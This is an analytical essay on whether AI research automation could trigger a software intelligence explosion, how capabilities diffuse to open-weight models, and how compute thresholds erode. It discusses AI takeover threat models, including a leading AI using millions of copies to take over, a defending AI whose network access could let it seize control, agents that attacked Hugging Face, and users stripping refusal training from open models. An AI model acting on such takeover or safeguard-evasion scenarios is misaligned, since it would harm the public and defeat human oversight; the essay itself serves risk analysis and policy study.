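Researchers can estimate *r* from human research, which also has diminishing returns. Epoch AI's central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of planning. Eth and Davidson raised these figures to allow for gains in ability and improvements made after initial training, which gave a range of roughly 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the researchers behind the historical data had more chips every year. The second correction matters because the resulting range includes values on both sides of the threshold.

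Training a new model also takes months, which could slow the loop. Eth and Davidson reply that a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, it could finish a run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. They expect this bottleneck to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

### Simulating the explosion

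Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated what would happen next in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. From then on, software *S* improves according to

**d*S*/d*t* ∝ (*L*^α × *C*^(1 − α))^λ × *S*^(1 − β)**

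*L* is research labour, which grows in proportion to *S* because AIs supply it. *C* is the compute available for experiments, which stays fixed. α is the weight of labour relative to compute, λ accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. In this model *r* = λα/β. With the central values (α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25), *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the last.

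Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn from wide ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| λα, the effect of more parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

As software nears its limit, *r* falls steadily to zero. The estimate of how far away the limit is assumes that training the first such AI takes about 10²⁸ FLOP, ten thousand times the computation a human brain does while growing up. It then adds gains from learning more efficiently than a brain does, such as by studying for longer than a human lifetime or using better teaching material. The sizes of most of these gains are guesses.

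They concluded that there is about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in under one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. Three years of progress means a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute, roughly the step from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. In the simulation, all of this increase comes from software.

The median for *r* is sensitive to the assumptions behind it. Davidson and Houlden started from the 1.4 for image recognition and made five adjustments, each partly a matter of judgement. One raised *r* by 45 per cent to allow for improvements made after the initial training. If only that adjustment were removed, the median would be about 0.8, and progress would slow from the start. Another lowered *r* because some algorithms are useful only on larger computers, which the AIs in their scenario don't get. That reduction may be too small if, as Gundlach,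 Fogelson and colleagues found, most past gains came from changes that help more as compute grows.

The 60 per cent depends less on *r* than it may seem to. The simulation counts software as half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. The median initial speed-up is already eightfold, so the AIs could achieve this without further acceleration. It matters more whether 900 times as much labour makes research eight times as fast when the number of chips stays the same. In a survey, five AI researchers guessed that overall progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast.

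### The need for experiments

People who doubt the explosion point out that AI research is experimental. Nobody can tell just by thinking whether a new training method will work on a large model. Once AIs have removed the bugs and chosen the best experiments, additional AIs have little to do but wait for results. Later improvements also take more experiments to find, so progress on a fixed number of chips would eventually slow.

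How much a shortage of compute limits AI research depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and AI then raises the number of researchers to 10,000. If every advance takes a month of one researcher's work and one experiment, the laboratory still makes 100 advances a month, and 9,900 researchers are idle. Economists call such inputs perfect complements. If either a month's work or an experiment is enough for an advance, the inputs are perfect substitutes, and the number of advances rises from 200 to 10,100 a month, about 50-fold.

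A standard formula covers the cases in between. With equal weights for compute *C* and labour *L*, it is

**research output = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

where ρ is 1 for perfect substitutes. If ρ is negative, output has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise.

| ρ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | 50-fold | unlimited |
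| 0 | 10-fold | unlimited |
| −0.2 | 6-fold | 32-fold |
| −0.4 | 3.9-fold | 5.7-fold |
| −1 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| Perfect complements | no change | no change |

Researchers at Epoch AI noted that a study of American manufacturing implies a ρ of about −0.4 for labour and capital. If the same value holds for AI research, software progress could never become more than 5.7 times as fast without more chips. That is just short of the sixfold rate needed to fit three years of progress into one.

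Davidson answered them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He pointed out that such studies usually cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an explosion would increase labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers but not of cleverer or faster ones. Eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the best one. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the supply of experiments isn't fixed.

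A commenter added that the formula applies in both directions. If a company had today's researchers but only an abacus to compute with, a negative ρ would imply that modern chips could speed up its AI research only a few times over, which is absurd. A low ceiling on the speed-up may be realistic for modest changes in the ratio of labour to compute, but the formula can't be right over such a large range.

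Davidson's best argument is the one about experiments that need less computation, because it challenges the assumption behind the objection. He also finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible, but he bases this mostly on his own reasoning about what clever AIs could do and on conversations with researchers. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that the difference matters little early in an explosion. But with 1,000 times the labour, research under the formula is 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 and only 10 times as fast if it is −0.2. His simulation with Houlden uses 0. Four months earlier, Davidson had called that value probably a bit too high, so the simulation's 60 per cent figure is probably somewhat too high as well. His own estimate, allowing for the bottleneck, was a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone would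 raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

### What AI companies buy

Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at what AI companies buy. If a company can easily use compute in place of staff, it should buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. They used figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

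The first calculation gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute of 2.58, so labour could replace compute quite easily. The second gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and compute perfect complements.

The results differ because the two calculations use different second inputs. The first uses raw compute, which became far cheaper relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as they would if it could replace staff. The second uses the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest model. If the price of a FLOP halves while the largest model grows tenfold, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Such experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies still spent a growing share of their budgets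 on them, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first calculation. But accounting for the size of the largest model changed the answer completely, and it shouldn't have changed it at all if the first calculation were right. The second calculation also has a serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed.

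The study also had only 27 observations, one per company per year. A commenter calculated that its method puts OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, although the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. An error that stayed the same size over time would not bias the result, but nobody knows whether this one did.

In his earlier reply to Epoch AI, Davidson also argues that small experiments may make full-size ones unnecessary. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. He adds that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the world could run fewer and fewer full-size experiments, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. This second point is weaker if much of the measured improvement came from scale.

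Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the data behind this debate are less reliable than most people realise. AI researchers have guessed that they would progress about 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of their usual compute. A laboratory could test that guess by giving some of its teams fewer chips.

### More copies and better copies

In the models so far, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

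Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow the rest of the research. The supply of AI labour doesn't grow if only capability improves, because the same chips are spread over more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, so there are two versions of *r*, and both must be greater than 1.

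Tadepalli divides the logarithmic growth rate of AI's efficiency at fixed tasks (0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year) by that of research staff (0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year). The result is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

The capability estimate uses METR's measure of the longest tasks that AI completes half the time. Their length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. Judging by how long METR's test tasks take people, each doubling lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work it couldn't do before. The resulting estimate is 3.45, well above 1.

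The 95 per cent intervals are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, though Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. If efficiency grows threefold a year, its *r* is about 1.3, but at Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' rate of 2.1-fold it is below 0.9. Whether the loop can sustain itself therefore depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is disputed.

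Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it can't settle the argument about bottlenecks. Tadepalli also assumes that people always do some of the research tasks, whereas Davidson and Houlden start from full automation.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study the feedback loop between AI progress and AI research as it works today, with people still doing much of the research. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. A rough estimate, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, is about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, and the figure has been rising. By this estimate, AI was already speeding up AI research in September 2026, but not enough for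 the acceleration to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might improve quickly at optimising AI systems without improving much at other work. An AI that became very good at speeding up training runs would not necessarily get better at deceiving people or running a factory. Rapid improvement limited to such narrow skills would add much less to the risk of takeover, at least until developers used the better methods to train more broadly capable systems.

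### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that any such loop could run for long. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that self-improving AI would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs equally strong evidence, because many things grow explosively for a while and then level off. For example, a well-known 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

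Research usually gets harder as it goes on. Keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. A single slow step can also limit how much a whole process speeds up. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the process becomes only ten times as fast.

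The fact that research gets harder over time does not by itself rule out an explosion, because *r* already accounts for the rising difficulty. Davidson has estimated that the price of computing on AI chips halved about five times for each doubling of cumulative research spending between 2006 and 2022, though he thinks the estimate may be too high. So *r* can be well above 1 even when each step takes more effort than the last.

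Thorstad is more persuasive about how long growth would last. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer would build proportionately more intelligent machines. His example was Alan Turing, who was only slightly better at design than other people but invented the computer. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of a field, when easy discoveries were still available, is no evidence about the hundredth round of improvement.

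The same objection applies to any *r* measured today. Davidson and Houlden partly answer it by making *r* fall as software improves. In their median case, *r* drops below 1 after about a sixth of the possible doublings, and progress then slows. But the distance to the limit is their least certain input, so they can't show that growth would last long enough to satisfy Thorstad.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, such as in chess ratings. Whether the gains look linear depends on the scale. A 400-point lead in chess means odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in rating multiplies the odds of winning. METR's measure of task length, published after Thorstad wrote, has grown about sevenfold a year since 2023. However, neither chess ratings nor task length measures intelligence, and Thorstad is right that people who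 predict an explosion should say what they expect to grow.

If Thorstad is right, rivals and governments have more time to react to each advance, and anyone who expects a takeover has to explain how AI could take over with less extreme abilities. Karnofsky tries to do this with his argument from the number of copies. Three years of progress in one year would fall far short of the explosion Thorstad rejects, but it could still outpace efforts to make AI safe.

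### How quickly the stock of chips can grow

The fixed stock of chips in these models is a simplification, but over a few months it is fairly realistic, because large computing projects take years. In 2025, Epoch AI compared the lead times, meaning the delay between planning a project and being able to use it:

| What a developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
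| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors could in principle finance several increases at once, but Epoch AI expects them to wait to see what each one earns before financing the next, so growth slows as lead times get longer. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but with the longer lead times Epoch AI expects this around 2035.

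Some data centres are built much faster than the typical one to two years. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. A developer can also grow faster than construction allows by taking over existing capacity, as Anthropic did when it rented that data centre, but such deals don't add to the world's supply. Sales of AI computing power have grown more slowly since 2024 than in 2023, which fits the prediction of a slowdown, although lead times may not be the only cause.

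### What cheaper computation changes

Handing AI research over to AIs makes progress more sensitive to the price of chips, because AIs need chips both to think and to run experiments. Suppose chip rents rise by 40 per cent and a developer's budget stays the same. The developer can then afford 29 per cent fewer copies of its AI researchers and 29 per cent fewer experiments. With the central values in Davidson and Houlden's equation, software progress slows by about 18 per cent. If the researchers are human, their number doesn't depend on rents, and the same increase slows progress by only about 10 per cent.

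Higher rents do not change *r* in this equation, though. A loop that would have accelerated at lower rents still does, but each stage takes about 22 per cent longer.

Compute matters more if experiments impose a hard ceiling on the pace of research. By the substitution formula, ten times as many chips raise the ceiling tenfold, but if price-performance keeps improving at its recent rate, it will be nearly six years before a fixed budget buys that many. An explosion lasting a year would therefore depend mostly on the chips a developer already had or could take from other uses, such as serving customers.

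Cheaper chips don't allow more experiments if researchers need full-size experiments and developers keep enlarging their models. A laboratory that gets ten times as much compute and trains a model ten times as large can run no more full-size experiments than before. To run more, it would have to stop enlarging its biggest model for a while and use the gains from cheaper chips and better algorithms for experiments instead.

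## Wider access and limits on training

The chips and methods that help the largest laboratories eventually help other developers too. As they spread, more people can build an AI system that could take over. They also weaken the most common plan for preventing such a system, which is to monitor or ban large training runs, because that plan works only while dangerous systems need large runs.

### The access effect and the performance effect

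*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given ability costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that any given budget, even the largest, buys more ability each year.

Their example of the access effect is a program that classifies photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93 per cent accuracy. Training such a program cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over those four years, chips of the same speed became about four times cheaper. If better methods halved the compute needed every nine months, they reduced it about 40-fold over the same period. Together, these changes would cut the cost about 160-fold, close to the actual 200-fold fall.

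In their model, the performance *p* that a developer gets from an investment of *i* dollars is

***p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))**

where *f*ₕ converts dollars into FLOP and *f*ₐ converts FLOP into performance. Both functions improve over time, and they improve for everyone. The developer with the most money therefore reaches each new ability first, and the others follow in order of wealth. If effective compute per dollar grows at a steady rate, the wait is

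**delay = ln(ratio of budgets) ÷ ln(yearly growth)**

If the effective compute a dollar buys grows 4.5-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget can afford the leader's current level of compute in about 18 months, and one with a thousandth of the budget can afford it in a little over four and a half years. By then the leader can afford a thousand times as much effective compute on an unchanged budget, so it has probably developed abilities that nobody else has.

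Dangerous abilities should arrive in the same order. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recently tested whether AI could take control of the best-protected part of a simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median cost of a successful run was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so the attack was already getting cheaper. A real company would be harder to attack, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

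### When the order could fail

As Pilz and colleagues point out, the simple model wrongly assumes that budgets stay constant, that all developers get each improvement at the same time, and that people can use only the models they train themselves.

Leading developers have raised their budgets much faster than anyone else, and they increasingly keep their methods secret. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Both trends lengthen the delay before others can match the leaders' newest abilities. If the leaders' effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the effective compute that a fixed budget buys grows 4.5-fold, the delay for a developer on that budget grows by about ten months every year.

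Other departures from the model could let followers catch up or even go first. For example, performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the richest developer gains nothing on that task by training a bigger system. If some dangerous ability also has a ceiling, the leaders lose their advantage in it once followers reach that ceiling, though the leaders can still run more copies.

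Specialised models can also take little compute to train. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. They worry that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Takeover seems to require much broader abilities, so this exception matters more for misuse. The more important exception for takeover is a far more efficient method of the kind Steven Byrnes expects, which a small group might find and keep secret.

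A leading developer could also be the first to build a model with a dangerous ability and not notice it. Developers discover some of what their models can do only after millions of people have started using them, when a warning may come too late.

### How far behind open models are

The weakest assumption is that people can use only the models they train, because some companies publish their models' parameters. So the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model of equal ability is a better measure of the delay than any calculation based on budgets.

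*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Any single figure therefore depends a good deal on the date of measurement.

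Lee and Barry (2026) made a similar comparison of hacking skills for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Two government bodies have run their own tests: AISI, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. The table also includes an average that Epoch AI calculated from its general index of AI capabilities.

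| Source | Ability | Open model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 3 months |
| Raschka | General | Ergo (Amazon), the best American one | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
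| Lee and Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 6–7 months |

It isn't clear that the delay is shrinking. AISI measured a delay of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the delay in open models' hacking ability has shrunk. But by Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3 in 2026.

The true delay is probably longer than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The gaps probably differ because developers of open models train them for the public tests. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives a median guess that the model is six months behind, and he expects it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. Leading laboratories also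 have stronger models that they haven't released, so an ability may exist for some time before the release from which the delay is measured.

Someone who can download a model may not be able to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, cites one recommended set-up with 64 or more AI chips and another with at least eight of Nvidia's GB300s. If a GB300 rents for $10 an hour, eight cost $80 an hour. Few hobbyists could run Kimi K3, but a company or a criminal gang could. The best open models that fit on one server or one chip score well below the leaders. Still, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best AI from no more than a year earlier.

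### Why copying is cheaper than retraining

If effective compute per dollar grows 4.5-fold a year, a group with $1 million will be able to afford a training run in about two years that would cost $19 million today. Copying the finished model takes a few minutes on a fast connection, and the recipient doesn't need to understand how it was trained.

A company that sells access to a model over the internet can monitor how customers use it, block some requests and withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. The company permanently loses these options once it publishes the model's parameters. Users can usually reverse the training that makes an open model refuse harmful requests, and safeguards barely interfered with AISI's tests of open models.

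A thief can get the same file without the developer's consent. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, governments and perhaps terrorist groups to attempt such theft. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, podcast host Rob Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model parameters from American companies, but he offers no evidence that it is. If that were happening, China's delay would be close to zero, and comparing published models would not reveal it.

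Distillation is slower but doesn't require a break-in, because a developer needs only the stronger model's answers. People disagree about how much this helps. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 owes something, but far from everything, to Anthropic's Claude models, while Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects thinks distillation contributed at most a relatively small part. Moonshot also built the largest open model up to that time, with 2.8 trillion parameters, so its results were still expensive.

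All three routes work only if someone else has already built the stronger model. If the leaders stopped at some level of ability, followers would have nothing better to copy, and the delay would again depend on budgets and methods.

### One leader or many followers

In Karnofsky's takeover scenario, the AI belongs to a leading developer. It would be the most capable in the world, so no equally capable AI would be available to detect or resist it. It would also have the most hardware. OpenAI's computers at the end of 2025, equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, could run about 7 million copies, assuming each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and the chips run at 40 per cent utilisation. Under the same assumptions, a small developer with 800 chips could run about 3,200 copies.

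Alternatively, a system from one of many later developers could take over. Each of these systems would be weaker than the best AI of its day, but there would be far more of them. Suppose each of five leading developers has a 1 per cent chance of producing an AI that takes over. If the chances are independent, the total risk is about 5 per cent. With 200 later developers, each with the same 1 per cent chance, the total risk is about 87 per cent.

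That calculation leaves out the defenders, who by then would have better AI than the newcomers. If they stopped 99 of every 100 such attempts, the risk from the 200 later developers would fall to 2 per cent, below the risk from the five leaders. The comparison depends mostly on how well defence works against a system that is several months behind. It also depends on whether defences fail independently, because the risk would be far higher than 2 per cent if every later system could exploit the same weakness.

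Some evidence suggests that later developers are less careful. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes open models as far behind on safety, based on tests of GLM-5.2. CAISI's own findings were mixed. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but seemed harder to hijack than some other Chinese open models. These tests mainly measure protection against misuse by people, and a model that answers too many questions may still have no objectives that conflict with anyone's.

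Wealthy developers can be careless too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, belonged to OpenAI. The leading companies' systems seem the more urgent danger, because they come first and nobody has a more capable system to use against them. These systems are also easier to watch, because there are only a handful of companies to inspect.

Careless followers matter most if the leading developers behave well. Pilz and colleagues imagine a leading developer that correctly recognises a model as uncontrollable and refuses to deploy it. As training gets cheaper, more developers become able to build such a model, and eventually one of them may deploy it. The leader's refusal would then only have delayed deployment, though perhaps by years, since nobody could copy or distil a model that its developer had kept secret and secure.

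### Better AI for defenders

Some people expect the leaders' advantage to protect everyone else. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that well-built AI will be one of the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells such AI, but Pilz and colleagues make much the same case. A leader's model can look for security flaws before weaker models find them, and the leader can run many more copies of it.

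The clearest evidence comes from computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic gave 13 large American companies early access to Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. A study reported in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* compared these companies with 267 Chinese technology firms that couldn't use the model. The 13 companies disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than expected. The increase was about 40 per cent when they were compared with 26 large firms outside China, which is probably the fairer figure because Anthropic had chosen prominent companies. The study did not measure how many attacks the companies prevented.

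Attackers have useful AI too. Mediafax also reports a test by the evaluation company Vals in which a restricted OpenAI model achieved 81 per cent of its objectives in simulated break-ins and an open DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent. On the harder of the two networks, OpenAI's model scored 27 out of 31 and DeepSeek's scored 21. Each attempt cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's, so an attacker using DeepSeek's could make up for some of the difference by trying more often.

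Finding a flaw first doesn't protect users until they install the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack the Firefox browser from security fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A better model would help defenders find flaws faster, but it wouldn't by itself get the fixes to users sooner.

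In October 2026 so many serious software flaws became public that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees the strain on security teams as a sign that the system is working, because more people are repairing the internet's software. He also expects the number of newly found flaws to keep rising for a long time before it levels off.

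Biology may favour attackers more strongly. Pilz and colleagues point out that a very capable model might fail to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model had designed. A further difficulty in defending against takeover is that the defending AI must itself be trustworthy. To stop a fast attack, it may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for human approval. If its objectives conflict with what people want, that access and permission would give it much of what it needs to take over.

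### Compute thresholds

Governments have so far used compute thresholds in law mainly to decide which developers must follow extra rules. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold or change the threshold.

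California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, including later rounds of training. Developers that exceed it must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Neither the Californian nor the European law forbids training above its threshold. At October 2026 compute rental prices, a training run costs about $19 million at the European threshold and $190 million at the Californian one.

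In 2025, Aaron Scher and others proposed an international agreement, which *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, summarises. Countries would ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute and move every large group of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards, restrict research that makes training more efficient, and let rival countries check their compliance. People could keep using existing models.

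The agreement focuses on training because training is much easier to control than use. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch even small groups of chips. They couldn't rely on a promise to delete it, because a training run leaves copies on many machines and no country can prove to another that it has erased them all.

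### How the thresholds erode

According to Barnett, a limit on training works only if dangerous models need large, monitored groups of chips, and if models below the limit are harmless. Better algorithms gradually make both conditions false. Inspectors can respond by lowering the limit and monitoring smaller groups, but each change affects more people. If someone could train a dangerous model on a single home graphics card, Barnett thinks controlling compute would probably become infeasible.

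The calculation for one chip is simple. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation does about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take it 800 years. The wait until it could do an equivalent run in one year is

**years = ln(800) ÷ ln(yearly gain from better methods)**

The next table also shows the wait for a group of 16 chips, which would need 50 years today.

| Yearly gain | One H100 | 16 H100s |
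|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 14 years | 8 years |
| 3-fold | 6 years | 3.6 years |
| 6-fold | 3.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 16-fold | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 60-fold | 1.6 years | 1 year |

The training then takes another year. Replacing the H100 with newer chips at the same price would shorten the waits, from 6 years to about 4.5 in the threefold row.

Neither end of Barnett's range, 3-fold to 60-fold, is safe to extrapolate. Much of the 3-fold rate may come from methods that help only in large training runs, which a single chip can't do. The owner of one chip might get something closer to the 1.6-fold figure that Patel and Han measured in very small runs. Memory is another obstacle, because an H100 has 80 gigabytes, and the parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model take up 100 gigabytes even at one byte each. However, the 3-fold estimates mostly leave out reasoning training and other recent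 improvements, so the true rate for a large developer could be higher.

The sixtyfold rate comes from about two years in which followers were catching up with the leaders. If it continued for six years, it would cut a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP to about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, roughly what a 100-billion-parameter model uses to write one or two pages, so progress would have to slow long before then. An agreement that stopped leading developers from building better models would also remove the main thing fast followers learn from.

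The agreement's limits on research are meant to slow the erosion directly. Barnett thinks they would be necessary for any restraint that lasted more than a few months. Few people can currently make important advances in AI, which would help inspectors keep track of them, but the limits would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Governments also can't take back a method once people know it, and Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

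Scattered hardware makes each of these problems worse. Relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, but even a small share of the total is enough for a lot of computation. One per cent of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 is equivalent to 200,000 H100s, which could do about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, five times the amount used to train Grok 4. Inspectors would therefore need to know where nearly all the chips are, and the number outside the main data centres is growing.

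Barnett recommends acting early, since nobody can tell in advance how many scattered chips or how much algorithmic progress would be too much. Governments could track chips, keep their production in a few countries, and encourage small users to rent computing power over the internet instead of buying chips. These steps would be less burdensome than a ban and would keep a ban possible. But they would also keep the hardware in the hands of a few large companies, where a leader's own system would have the most copies to work with. The policy would reduce that danger too only if the companies were closely supervised.

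### What a compute count misses

Training compute is a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. Some developers get far more out of their compute than others, so two models on the same side of a threshold can differ greatly in ability. A distilled model may owe much of its ability to a larger model whose training compute isn't included in the distilled model's total. Training compute also doesn't measure a model's objectives, how long it reasons before it answers, how many copies work together or what tools they can use.

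A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. It misses efficient models that can do what only huge ones once did, and it covers more and more ordinary models as budgets grow. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Pilz and colleagues, but a start-up can now afford a run of that size.

Compute has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts and an inspector can check it from chips and electricity, whereas nobody can test a model until it exists. A compute threshold is therefore most useful for deciding which projects to examine, and the finished models still have to be tested to establish what they can do. A ban can't rely on those tests, because they would come after someone had created the dangerous model.

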